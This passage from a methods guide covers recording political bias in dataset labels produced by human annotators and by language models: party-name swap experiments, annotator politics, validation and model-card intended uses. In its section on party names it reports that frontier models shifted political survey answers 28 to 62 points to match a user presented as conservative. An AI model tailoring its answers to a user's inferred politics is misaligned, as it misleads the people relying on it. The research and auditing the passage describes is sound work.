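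Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, reran the analysis on the original data. Compared with no party name, the Greens' name raised the probability of a "positive" label by 22 percentage points, and nearly all of these labels would otherwise have been "neutral". The Freedom Party's name pushed labels the other way, cutting the odds of a more favourable label by about 60 percent. (The abstract of the original paper describes the Freedom Party result the other way round, but the replicated coefficient is clearly negative.)

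The names of the two mainstream parties, the Social Democrats and the People's Party, had no detectable effect on the labels, though with ten annotators the estimates are imprecise. For the Social Democrats, the best estimate is no effect, but the data are also compatible with the name raising the odds of a favourable label by half or lowering them by a third.

The results also suggest that annotators relied on the party name mainly when a statement was ambiguous. Voters have good reason to read a vague promise in the light of a party's record, but in training data this means that "modern and objective" is labelled positive in one place and negative in another, for reasons that may not be in the text the classifier receives. The documentation should therefore state whether annotators could see the party, speaker or outlet. The AllSides labels that Baly and colleagues used were hard to interpret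 because this information was missing.

### How much the annotators' own politics matter

The evidence is mixed on whether annotators' own views affect their labels. In the most careful measurement on a stance dataset, *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020) found a real but tiny effect. They asked 398 annotators whether statements from American news articles agreed with, disagreed with or were neutral towards the opinion that global warming is a serious concern. There were 2,050 statements, and eight people labelled each one. Of the annotators, 46 percent were Democrats, 21.2 percent Republicans and 28.8 percent independents.

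To separate the people from the statements, Luo and colleagues used an ordinal model, which treats the three labels as steps on a single scale. Each statement *i* gets a number *q*, which is higher the more it seems to agree with the target opinion. Each annotator *j* gets a number *w*, which is higher the more readily that person sees agreement. The model adds the two and compares the sum with two cut-off points, *c*₁ and *c*₂:

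- P(disagree) = 1 − g(*q* + *w* − *c*₁)
- P(neutral) = g(*q* + *w* − *c*₁) − g(*q* + *w* − *c*₂)
- P(agree) = g(*q* + *w* − *c*₂)

Here g is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the cut-offs are −1 and 1 and a statement is at 0. An annotator with no bias (*w* = 0) chooses "agree" 27 percent of the time and "disagree" equally often. If *w* rises to 0.1, "agree" rises to 29 percent and "disagree" falls to 25. The model then estimates whether the average *w* differs between groups, such as Republicans and everyone else. Because each annotator has their own *w*, one unusual Republican is unlikely to create the appearance of a party-wide difference.

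Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other annotators to choose "agree". Luo and colleagues had predicted the direction of this effect, reasoning that people sceptical of global warming are quicker to hear a statement as alarmist. Women were 1.04 times as likely as men to choose "agree", so gender mattered about as much as party. Democrats were less likely than other annotators to choose it, but this effect weakened once the model accounted for other characteristics.

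Labellers with different political affiliations can disagree widely about what is offensive. For *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues had Democrats, Republicans and independents judge 2,310 YouTube comments on American cable news. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sides agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Democrats and independents agreed most, with a kappa of 0.43. On comments about guns, some pairs fell below zero. Independents agreed with Republicans fairly often about abortion but hardly at all about guns. However, the comments were harder to judge than average, because the researchers chose them so that about a third had split a panel of nine automatic classifiers almost evenly, compared with a tenth of the full collection.

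The effect of annotators' politics can also depend on the label. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, asked 34 crowdworkers to apply five labels to 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election. They measured association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). For "speculation", V was 0.27 with the annotator's ideology and 0.17 with their party. Centrists used that label most, so the difference was not simply between left and right. "Hate speech" had the second-strongest association, with V a little under 0.2 for ideology, and annotators further to the right applied it more often. For "conspiracy", V was only 0.06 for ideology and 0.07 for party. Use of "satire" did not differ notably between parties.

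These figures probably overstate how much politics explains. The test behind them treats some 3,000 labelling decisions as independent, but 34 people made them, and only three were Republicans. If one of those three labelled text as hate speech much more readily than most people, the result would look like a party difference. Wang and colleagues also found associations of up to 0.15 with whether the annotator lived in the country or the city. That could be a real influence, but almost any trait will correlate with something in a group this small.

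Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, allowed for such habits by reanalysing four datasets of harmful language with a separate baseline for every annotator and every text. They then shrank small or uncertain effects towards zero and kept only those that clearly remained. In two of the datasets, with 262 and 1,385 annotators, no characteristic of the annotators had a remaining effect on its own, including political orientation, which both datasets had recorded. Most of the remaining effects concerned the wording, such as the number of hateful or negative words. An earlier analysis of the smaller dataset had found differences between groups of annotators, which Maurer and colleagues think may have disappeared because of the individual baselines.

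Ideology did matter in combination with other factors. In the larger of the two datasets, older conservatives gave lower hate speech ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. An average over all ages would largely hide this. Maurer and colleagues also cite research by Sap and others, in which conservative annotators found anti-Black statements less toxic, and African American English more toxic, than other annotators did. Effects like these would partly cancel out in an overall comparison of conservatives with liberals, so a null result for a whole dataset doesn't rule out large gaps on particular texts. The technique is also deliberately strict and will miss some weak effects.

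Another approach is to group the labels first and check the annotators' politics afterwards. In *Voices in a Crowd*, Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024) used MBIC, the dataset of biased wording in news. Its 784 annotators were 44.3 percent left-leaning, 26.7 percent right-leaning and 29.1 percent in the centre. The researchers trained models to predict each person's label for each sentence from the sentence and an anonymous ID, with no other information about the person. They then used the models' internal representations to sort the labels into clusters of similar behaviour. Their best setup produced 19 clusters, seven of which had a political mix clearly different from that of the whole pool. As the researchers had argued from the start, people who share a political label often don't annotate alike.

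The effect of annotators' politics on their labels varies in size with the question, the topic and the text, so a reader can't assume that left-wing annotators produce left-wing labels, or that they don't. The only way to measure the effect in a given dataset is to record the annotators' politics and compare the labels from each political group.

### When the mix of annotators decides the label

The effect on the finished dataset also depends on how many annotators of each kind there were. Take a sentence that 70 percent of Democrats, 20 percent of Republicans and 50 percent of everyone else would call biased. (The rates are invented.) The share of all annotators who call it biased is the average of the three rates, weighted by each group's share of the pool. For the global warming pool, that is:

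0.46 × 70 + 0.212 × 20 + 0.328 × 50 = 52.8 percent

If the three groups were equal in size, the figure would be 46.7 percent. Majority voting would label the sentence "biased" in one dataset and "not biased" in the other, even though no annotator's judgment had changed. The table applies the same invented rates to real annotator pools, counting MBIC's left, right and centre as Democrats, Republicans and others.

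| Pool | Democrats | Republicans | Others | Would call the sentence biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming statements, 398 annotators | 46% | 21.2% | 32.8% | 52.8% |
| MBIC, 784 annotators | 44.3% | 26.7% | 29.1% | 50.9% |
| 2024 election posts, 34 annotators | 41.2% | 8.8% | 50% | 55.6% |
| Cable news comments, pilot, 117 annotators | 66% | 23% | 11% | 56.3% |
| Cable news comments, final study, 753 annotators | 35% | 35% | 30% | 46.5% |
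| Equal thirds | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 46.7% |

Only the final study of cable news comments used political quotas. After seeing the imbalance in their pilot, Weerasooriya and colleagues reserved at least six of the twenty labelling places on each comment for each political group. In the four other real pools, Democrats or left-leaning people well outnumbered Republicans or right-leaning people, and all four pools would have labelled the sentence "biased".

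Only a few members of a pool see any one sentence, so in practice the flip is a matter of probability. If five people drawn at random from the global warming pool vote on this sentence, the majority says "biased" 55 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for five drawn from a pool of equal thirds. For a single sentence, chance matters more than the make-up of the pool, but the difference would add up over thousands of sentences like this one.

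The invented rates are also far apart. Luo and colleagues measured a much smaller gap, 42 percent for Republicans against 40 for everyone else. With that gap, raising the Republican share from 21.2 percent to a third would move the total by about a quarter of a percentage point, and hardly any majority labels would change. A lopsided pool does harm only where the groups disagree a lot, so to judge a dataset, a reader needs to know how differently the groups labelled as well as each party's share.

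Equal thirds aren't the correct mix either, since they give each group the same weight whatever its size in the population. A newspaper that wants to moderate comments might prefer a pool that resembles its readers, and a researcher who studies how conservatives perceive the news needs conservatives. The documentation can't determine which pool is right, but it can include enough detail for someone with a different purpose to recalculate.

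### What to record

The entry should cover recruitment first, because it largely determines the rest. It should give the platform or course the annotators came from, the conditions they had to meet and any quotas. Wang and colleagues accepted only crowdworkers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 95 percent. They introduced strict conditions after earlier workers had marked every box as true or every box as false. Such rules improve the labels, but the entry should tell readers that they also favour people who do this work for a living.

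The entry should include the annotators' country even when it seems obvious. Nearly all the research on annotators' politics is American, and its findings may not hold in other countries. A meta-analysis that Vallejo Vera and Driggers cite found gender biases among American annotators that did not appear among Dutch ones. The experts in the hate speech example were mostly native speakers of Danish judging tweets by Americans and Australians, which could have affected their labels as much as their feminism.

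The exact question used to measure political orientation is as important as the answers. Wang and colleagues asked the same 34 people about both ideology and party, and "speculation" was much more strongly associated with ideology than with party. "Independent" is an especially ambiguous answer. Weerasooriya and colleagues cite a Gallup survey in which about 48 percent of American independents leaned towards the Democrats and 42 percent towards the Republicans, so a follow-up question about leanings would reassign most of the group. Outside the United States, a left-right scale or a question about the last vote may work better than party identity.

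In *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) tested their own model, which scores how positive a text is from 0 to 100. Twenty annotators, all psychology students, had labelled 10,000 texts for it. When the researchers gave the model only the names of Polish politicians, it scored those from the main centrist opposition coalition almost 6 points higher than those from the right-wing government. The gap shrank to about 1.5 points after they removed 459 texts naming the politicians and retrained the model.

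Five months after the labelling, Plisiecki and colleagues sent the annotators two questions, one on income differences and one on gay rights. Fifteen of the twenty replied. All fifteen supported gay people's freedom to live as they wish, but they were divided on income differences. The model's scores did not favour the left, however. It scored the far-right opposition about as highly as the centrist opposition, so the researchers suspected that the annotators simply disliked the government, an attitude neither question had covered.

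The annotators may not have caused the gap, because removing the 459 texts removed both their labels and whatever the writers had said about the politicians. Plisiecki and colleagues argue that the tone of those texts did not explain the gap, but they measured tone using the same annotators' ratings. It would have helped to ask all twenty annotators a question about the government when they were hired.

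This suggests asking annotators about the subject of the dataset as well as their general politics. Luo and colleagues asked their annotators for their views on global warming, and a team labelling posts on rent control could ask its annotators whether they rent. In one of the datasets that Maurer and colleagues reanalysed, the only annotator characteristics that remained in all three samples were reactions to the comment itself, such as whether the person thought it should be removed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because wanting a comment removed is close to calling it toxic.

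Version 3 has a place for training and for links to the instructions, but political datasets need the full text of both. Luo and colleagues gave annotators six practice items and told them that a writer "agrees" if the text supports someone aligned with the target opinion. Under that rule, praise for a climate activist counts as concern about global warming. The rule is reasonable, but it is also a political judgement that shaped the labels before annotation began. Careful wording doesn't remove the annotators' influence, even when they are told, as the Polish students were, to rate the emotion they read in the text and not their own reaction.

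Pay affects who takes the work and how long they spend on it, and it is most useful to report it as an hourly rate. Luo and colleagues paid $12 an hour, and Wang and colleagues paid $15. Weerasooriya and colleagues paid 10 cents a comment, which comes to $6 an hour for someone who spends a minute on each comment and $12 for someone who spends 30 seconds.

Describing agreement between annotators takes more than one number. Wang's crowdworkers agreed on "satire" 92 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.16, because satire is rare and people who nearly always answer "no" will often agree by chance. Political datasets should report agreement within each political group and between groups. If Republicans agree with one another and Democrats do too, but the two groups disagree, the label is politically contested. If nobody agrees with anybody, the text is probably ambiguous or the instructions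 are poor. For example, "The global warming debate is over" drew all three labels in Luo's data, and either side could have said it.

Agreement among annotators also doesn't show that their labels are right. Weerasooriya and colleagues asked annotators to predict what members of other political groups would find offensive. Democrats and independents agreed with each other most when predicting Republicans' reactions, but both predicted them badly. A moderation team without Republicans could therefore label text as "offensive to Republicans" very consistently and still be wrong about what offends them.

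Finally, the entry should explain how several people's labels became one. Wang and colleagues took the majority of three labels, which makes a two-to-one split look the same as a unanimous vote. (Their paper also mentions five annotations per post, but three fits the 34 workers labelling about 88 posts each. The five may refer to the five categories.) Luo and colleagues instead estimated each annotator's bias and attentiveness, then used these to estimate the probability that a typical annotator would choose each label. Training a classifier on these probabilities instead of the single most likely label raised its validation accuracy by about 2 percentage points, which suggests that the disagreement held some information that a single label discards.

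### Every annotator's labels, or only the totals

The most complete record is a file with one row for each label, showing who gave it and that person's political orientation. Maurer and colleagues could revise the earlier result about groups of annotators only because the dataset's makers had released individual labels. Vitsakis and colleagues needed individual labels to look for patterns that no questionnaire had covered. A user who thinks a pool of annotators leans too far left can give its right-wing members more weight, but not if only the majority labels are available. Even the datasets that Maurer and colleagues praise for their detail don't record which texts an annotator saw together in one batch.

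The argument for publishing only totals is that annotators have political opinions, which European law protects. McMillan-Major and Bender advise reporting annotators' characteristics only for the dataset as a whole. Following this advice strictly would rule out publishing the file just described.

Demographic details can identify annotators in a small pool. The published summary of Wang's 34 annotators lists one socialist, one person who is very conservative and one with a doctorate. The 16 hate speech experts included one native speaker of Swedish. Such summaries do little harm by themselves, but if the experts' individual labels were published with their native languages, anyone who knew that a Swedish acquaintance had taken part could look up how she had labelled each tweet. People who judge hate speech about Islam and feminism have reason to worry about being identified this way.

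The risk is smaller in large pools, and the weak effect of politics on labelling reduces it further. If party hardly predicts how someone labels a statement about global warming, the labels reveal little about that person's party. Most of the risk comes from combining traits, since few annotators in a pool of several hundred will share the same age, state, education, religion and party. Luo and colleagues released their raw annotations, and Weerasooriya and colleagues released the individual labels of 753 annotators without identifying information.

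For a pool of that size, a sensible release would replace platform IDs with random numbers, give political orientation in three or four broad categories, and leave out any trait not needed to judge the labels. Readers could still use the random numbers to tell which labels came from the same person, as an analysis like that of Maurer and colleagues requires.

For a smaller pool, the curators could publish counts for each text, such as "Democrats: 4 of 6 biased; Republicans: 1 of 6". Readers can use these counts to recalculate the majority label for a different mix of annotators, but not to separate a party's view from one member's habits. If a group such as "very conservative" has only one member, its count reveals that person's answer. The curators can then merge categories, or release the individual labels only to researchers who sign an agreement, and state the terms under version 3's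 element on distribution.

Bender and Friedman suggest getting the annotators' permission. A team that wants it has to ask at recruitment and describe the planned file in plain words, because if it hires a thousand crowdworkers through a platform, it may be unable to reach them a year later.

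## Documenting labels produced by a language model

Many researchers now have people label a small sample of texts and use an LLM, called a model annotator, to label the rest, which costs much less. Wang and colleagues estimated that one crowdworker would cost $130 to give 1,000 election posts five labels each, while the six LLMs they tried cost between 5 cents and $8.97. The LLM's labels can also be accurate. *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* reports that GPT-4 identified American politicians' party from a single tweet with 93.4 percent accuracy, and that it beat human coders in all 11 countries tested.

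In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 93 papers on labelling with LLMs. They found that 85 recommended it, but 48 of those 85 disregarded validation.

### From codebook to label

Labeling starts with a codebook, which defines each label, and a prompt, which gives the model those definitions and the text. Wang and colleagues published their whole prompt, and comparing it with their paper shows why a summary is not enough. The paper describes "speculation" as bold assertions without credible evidence, but the prompt defines it as unverified claims circulated for political advantage and amplified in echo chambers. Nobody can judge from a single post whether a claim fits that definition. The prompt's definition of "hate speech" includes false statements that damage a person's reputation, so a made-up bribery story about a senator would count.

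A model may also apply its own interpretation of a category instead of the definition it is given, a possibility that *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) raises. Researchers can test for this by changing a definition and checking whether the labels change.

"ChatGPT" has meant many different models, so Wang and colleagues give dated identifiers, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, for the two OpenAI models they used. Even these identifiers may not help for long, since Google withdrew Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model they might have used, during the study. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, but hosts often run compressed versions. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe 2026) records that the study's host ran the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B at 8-bit precision.

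The main setting is temperature, which controls how random the output is. Researchers usually choose 0, but Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues warn in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026) that answers can still vary, and that some newer models don't let users set the temperature.

A script then turns the replies into labels. Wang and colleagues asked for "True" or "False" on each category and repeated the request when the format was wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash still left about 4 percent of posts without an answer on hate speech and satire, a problem no other category had. The researchers mention overloaded servers as a cause of missing answers, but overload is unlikely to affect only two categories. If the model tends to skip the most offensive posts, dropping them would make the election posts look less offensive than they were.

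Finally, people label a sample so that researchers can compare. Wang and colleagues used the crowdworkers' majority labels for this.

### What replaces "annotator demographic"

In version 3 of the data statement, McMillan-Major and Bender ask for demographic information about the training data of any system used to produce automatic labels, "to the extent possible". A team that trained its own stance detector on posts labelled by twenty students can supply this. The user of a closed model usually can't, because the company doesn't disclose who wrote the training text or who rated the model's answers during post-training. Denney and DiGiuseppe had this problem with JEV, a commercial classifier whose maker has not published its training data or architecture.

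Open training data would solve only part of the problem. Most documents in an open corpus such as Dolma 3 have no known author, and knowing every author still wouldn't be enough to predict how a model labels a vague sentence about asylum.

The guide tells authors to state explicitly what they don't know, so the entry should begin with those unknowns. It can then describe the people who wrote the prompt, since version 3 counts those who develop annotation guidelines among the annotators. The rest of the entry has to come from testing whose labels the model tends to match and whether a party's name changes its answer.

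Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, tested which annotators' labels language models match. They used four datasets that record annotators' gender and education, three of which also record race. Two datasets cover toxic comments, one covers offensive comments, and one covers the politeness of emails. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash each labelled the texts under three prompts, producing 75,223 labels. The researchers compared these with the labels of individual annotators.

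They also needed to allow for texts that people disagree about, and measured this with normalised entropy:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x) / log n

Here p(x) is the share of annotators who chose label x, and n is the number of labels. H is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. A four-to-one split between two labels gives 0.72.

This disagreement predicted the models' agreement with an annotator far better than any demographic trait. The estimated probability of agreement ranged only from 0.46 to 0.55 across groups, and no group had consistently higher agreement than the others. For example, the models agreed slightly more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but less on one of the toxicity datasets. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern.

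That may be right for the traits they tested, but they did not test party or ideology. They also merged everyone who isn't white into one category, which could hide differences. Someone could repeat the analysis with party in place of race, using the cable news comments that equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans labelled for Weerasooriya and colleagues.

### Swapping the party's name

The Austrian experiment, which swapped party names on immigration statements, can also be run on language models. *LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025) reports giving the 200 statements and the original instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Each model labeled every statement five times, once attributed to each of the four parties and once with no party named. Each request started a new session so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. The researchers repeated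 this ten times at temperature 0 and took the majority label.

| Party named | Change in probability of "positive" | Change in probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 points | −10.9 points |
| Social Democrats | +6.7 points | −5.6 points |
| Freedom Party | −15.9 points | +17.2 points |

The name of the centre-right People's Party had a weaker effect, shifting labels towards "negative". Statements that the models labelled neutral when no party was named were the most likely to change. Telling the models to ignore party names did not remove the effect.

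It is harder to say whether models are more biased than people. In their 2024 preprint, Vallejo Vera and Driggers estimate the effect of the Greens' name at 45.6 points for models and 22 for people. The 45.6 is for a middling statement, which the models would mostly have called neutral, whereas the 13.9 in the table is an average over all 200 statements, including clear ones that a party name hardly affects. The models' labels are also less erratic than those of ten people with different habits. When labels are less noisy, a bias of the same strength changes more of them on borderline statements, so part of the gap between models and people may come from the models' consistency. The models' bias is still a practical problem, because a consistent bias does not average out over a million sentences.

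Deleting party names before labelling removes the obvious cue, but if GPT-4 can usually identify a politician's party from one tweet, a model may still recognise the party.

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with 2026 models. The closest recent evidence comes from *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), which tested six frontier LLMs on political survey questions. When the prompt presented the user as a conservative Republican, answers moved 28 to 62 percentage points to the right. Presenting the user as a progressive Democrat had much less effect. The models gave opinions rather than labels, so the size of the effect may not carry over to labeling. Still, a prompt that begins "I work for a conservative think tank" could influence the labels, which is another reason to publish the full prompt.

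### What agreement with people can hide

Current models do well on simple tasks. Denney and DiGiuseppe reran seven published political science studies, one of which classified tweets by whether they were about content moderation. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, correctly labeled 91.1 percent of tweets from the 2021 sample and 84.2 percent of those from 2023. Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.2 and 79.6 percent.

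These scores cover only tweets on which two trained research assistants agreed. They disagreed on about 6 percent of the first sample and 14 percent of the second, so the test left out the hardest cases. The documentation should report how many texts were dropped this way, especially for political labels, where disagreement may be the most interesting result.

Wang and colleagues kept such posts and compared each LLM's labels with the crowd's majority label. The table gives Cohen's kappa for three of the five categories.

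| Category | Each LLM with the crowd's majority | Average pair of crowdworkers | Average pair of LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.56–0.62 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Hate speech | 0.28–0.46 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Speculation | 0.26–0.37 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

(For sensationalism and satire, the paper prints identical figures for all six models, which is probably a copying error.)

The LLMs seem to agree with the crowd more than its members agree with each other, but a majority label from three people is more stable than one person's label. High agreement between LLMs is also weak evidence that their labels are correct, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. The crowd whose labels served as the standard included only three Republicans.

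Wang and colleagues stress recall, the share of the crowd's positive labels that the models also found, which reached 0.90 for speculation. A model could get a perfect recall of 1 by labeling every post as speculation. The six LLMs applied that label to between 32.8 and 58.6 percent of posts, so switching models could raise the reported amount of speculation by almost 80 percent.

Correlation with human ratings can mislead because a constant error in the labels does not change it. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a panel of LLMs scored the political lean of other models' answers. The researchers checked 100 of the scores against ratings by three volunteers from their own lab and found a correlation of 0.626. The correlation would have been the same if the panel had placed every answer one point too far to the left.

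It helps to report which labels the model confused with which. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three open models on tweets about abortion. People had labelled 67.5 percent of the tweets as opposed. With a neutral prompt, Zephyr labelled 27.9 percent as opposed, and Mistral and Qwen each labelled 43.9 percent. All three mislabelled opposed tweets as having no stance, so anyone relying on them would have reported that opponents were a minority.

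### How a labelling choice becomes a finding

Labeling errors do the most harm when their rates differ between the groups a study compares. Suppose two parties each publish 1,000 sentences on immigration, of which 300 are negative. A model correctly labels all the negative sentences but also labels as negative 5 percent of party A's other sentences and 15 percent of party B's. The resulting counts are 335 negative sentences for A and 405 for B. The model is 93 percent accurate, but the false difference between the parties would be highly significant in a standard test.

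Baumann and colleagues measured how often labels produced by a language model lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including left-right positions in British manifestos, and used 18 models and 199 prompts to produce 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion from model labels as wrong if it differed from the conclusion from human labels on whether there was a significant difference, or on its direction.

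Their overall risk is half the sum of three error rates. For GPT-4o, the best model tested, these were 26.3 percent for false findings, 31.7 percent for missed ones and 4.3 percent for findings in the wrong direction:

(26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3) / 2 = 31.2 percent

If half the hypotheses are true, labels from the smallest models can be expected to lead to wrong conclusions about half the time, hardly better than the 52.6 percent for random labels.

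A dishonest researcher could do far worse by choosing whichever model and prompt gave the desired result. In 94.4 percent of cases where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Using only the seven best models reduced this to 69.7 percent. That is still alarming, because a reader who sees one respectable model and one sensible prompt can't tell how many others the researcher tried.

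The accidental risk may be overstated. A result that moves from just under the significance threshold to just over it counts as a wrong conclusion, and errors were most common near the threshold. The models are also old. In one of the worst tasks, labeling the ideology of tweets, Baumann and colleagues treat the correct label as objective, which presumably means it is the author's party. If so, the label is inherited from the author, and some of the model's "errors" may be fair readings of the tweet.

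*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) found a less serious problem in news articles. On partisan topics where human and model labels all showed an effect of sentiment on perceived ideology, the labels agreed on its direction, but those from models without task-specific training overstated its size.

Baumann and colleagues found that prompt style accounted for under 1 percent of the variation their regression explained. This doesn't show that prompts are harmless, because the regression explained only 15 percent of the total variation. It also held accuracy constant, which excludes the main way a better prompt helps.

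Researchers can use a human-labeled sample to correct a model's estimate as well as to measure its error. In the example, people checking a random sample of party B's sentences would find that the model overcounts negative ones by about 10.5 percentage points, and the researcher could subtract that from 40.5 percent. With a sample of 100 sentences, though, the correction is uncertain by about 6 points either way. Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off in formal correction methods, which sharply reduced false findings but raised the rate of missed or reversed ones by up to 60 points. Using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false findings to around 10 percent, compared with 30 to 38 percent for uncorrected model labels.

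None of this works unless the researchers draw the sample at random, or at least record each text's chance of selection. A hundred texts chosen because they looked clear can't be used to correct the labels on the rest.

### The minimum record

Other researchers need enough information to reproduce the labels or, failing that, to dispute them. The table lists the minimum to report and compares it with *GUIDE-LLM*, the checklist that Feuerriegel and colleagues published in July 2026.

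| Item | What to record | Status in GUIDE-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Model and date | Exact version, provider or host, dates of use | Core |
| Full prompt | Every instruction, definition and example; whether the party or outlet was visible | Core, except visibility |
| Settings and parsing | Temperature, reasoning level, number of runs, treatment of missing replies | Core |
| Validation sample | Size, method of selection, texts dropped, human and model label for each text | Core, except the paired labels |
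| Human annotators | Number, recruitment, instructions, politics | Core; asks for "relevant demographics" where judgement is subjective |
| Error by party | Error rates for each party's texts; effect of swapping party names | Optional, as a general check for bias |
| Sensitivity | Main result with at least one other model and one other prompt | Optional |

GUIDE-LLM has 14 core items, including some that this table lacks, such as shared code, privacy and financial ties to AI companies. Feuerriegel and colleagues chose them by polling experts, 68 in the first round and 80 in the second, and kept those that more than two thirds wanted. Comparison with other models and checks for bias missed that threshold and became optional. A critic of political labels would ask for these two items first, though making them optional is understandable in a checklist that also has to cover chatbots in psychology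 experiments. At least some researchers are already using the checklist. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), for example, includes it.

Other guidance partly addresses how to document these labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) includes a checklist that treats it as a warning sign if labels change with identity cues. Baumann and colleagues want researchers to report every model and prompt they tried and to register their choices before they start. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) covers ways to account for labelling errors in later analysis.

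Wang and colleagues would meet most of the minimum. They name all six models, print the prompt and describe the crowdworkers' politics. However, they give dated versions only for the two OpenAI models, they used only one prompt, and they don't report whether the models made more mistakes on posts attacking Democrats or on posts attacking Republicans. If the companies withdraw those models, nobody will be able to repeat the labelling exactly, but a critic could still have a more politically balanced group of people label a random sample of the released posts and calculate the missing error rates.

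## Stating intended uses and reporting errors by political group

Even with careful labelling, people can use a model for the wrong purpose. In a model card, the developer can state the model's intended uses and publish error rates in enough detail for readers to judge whether it suits other uses. But developers can easily write the statement so vaguely that it rules out no use, and report a single average that hides important errors.

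### A statement that someone could breach

The classifier that Volf and Simko built makes good practice material. It sorts English texts about American politics into left, centre and right, and their paper is frank about its limits but loose about its uses. They suggest that news aggregators could use it to offer readers a balanced mix, that others could audit what policy makers publish, and that similar tools could reveal "hidden political agendas". A developer working from those suggestions might write this (the wording is invented):

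This model classifies the political leaning of text and is suitable for media analysis, research and transparency tools. Its accuracy may vary, so users should exercise judgement.

A landlord who runs the model on applicants' Facebook posts could call that a transparency tool, so this statement rules out nothing. To make it checkable, the developer has to name the user, the decision, the unit that gets the label, the country, language and period of the text, and the human review expected. For the same classifier, that could look like this:

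| Element | Precise statement | A use that would breach it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Editors at a news aggregator | An advertiser buys the labels |
| Decision | Which articles on one story to show side by side | The site ranks right-leaning articles lower in search |
| Unit | One article, judged on its opening | Someone averages a journalist's articles to label the journalist |
| Country and language | American politics, in English | An editor labels articles on a Canadian election |
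| Period | Articles from 2024 or earlier; later ones only after a new test | An editor labels this week's news with no new test |
| Human review | An editor reads the article and can change the label before readers see it | The site publishes labels automatically |

Several of these limits follow from how Volf and Simko built the model. Their newest dataset appeared in 2024, and the model reads only the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text. The token limit made no measurable difference in their tests, probably because the political leaning of most texts is clear early on. But if an article presents one party's case in the opening paragraphs and rebuts it later, the model will classify the article by its opening alone.

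When stating intended uses, it is easy to forget to specify whether the model's output will be used to judge single posts, people or populations. A model that mislabels three posts in ten is a poor basis for any decision about a single post. Over a person's 200 posts, random mistakes mostly cancel out, but the model will put a satirist who writes in the voice of her opponents on the wrong side however many of her posts it classifies. For a population, such as everyone who commented on an election, whether the mistakes favor one side matters more than how many there are.

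"Human oversight" is nearly as vague as "exercise judgement" unless the developer describes what the reviewer does. An editor who has to approve 2,000 labels in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, which is too little time to read an article. The card should describe what the reviewer sees, whether she can overrule the model, and roughly how long a proper check takes.

A developer who states the intended use precisely also has to ask whether the model is good enough for it. The best type of model that Volf and Simko tried had F1 scores between 42 and 64 on four news collections with a centre class, when the collection being tested was left out of its training data. An editor would have to change roughly half the labels, and might reasonably decide to label everything by hand.

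The sample cards by Mitchell and colleagues contain both good and bad wording. The card for a toxicity scorer lists "a wide range of use cases", which excludes nothing, but it also states that the scorer is not for fully automated moderation or for judging specific individuals. An outsider could check whether a user had respected either limit, though people still used the service beyond its scope. The card for a smile detector rules out detecting emotion, because the annotators labelled smiles by appearance and didn't know what anyone felt. Similarly, if a political classifier's labels were assigned by outlet, its developer has no basis for claims about what an individual writer believes.

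Developers can't safely leave the statement of intended uses to a language model. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had one write cards for 48 models from the models' papers and files. Just over half of the cards were entirely correct, but the sections that need interpretation, such as caveats, resembled the original cards less than the factual sections did. A classifier's files would not show, for example, that its developer objects to landlords using it.

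### Untested uses, and uses that accuracy makes worse

Running a classifier trained on American text on speeches by German parties is out of scope because nobody knows whether it works. Germany's Free Democrats favour both low taxes and legal cannabis, so the model might place them on the left or the right depending on the speech. Germans could label a few hundred speeches to test the model against. If it did well, the developer could remove the restriction.

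Inferring a named person's politics is out of scope for a different reason, one that no test result could remove. A more accurate model would better help an employer avoid hiring trade unionists, or a police force list the government's critics, and would leave the people it identified worse off. This use may also be illegal in the EU, where the GDPR protects data that reveal political opinions.

If a card lists both uses under "not recommended", somebody may eventually measure 95 percent accuracy on individuals and treat the restriction as lifted. The developer can prevent this by writing down what evidence would lift each restriction, or that none would:

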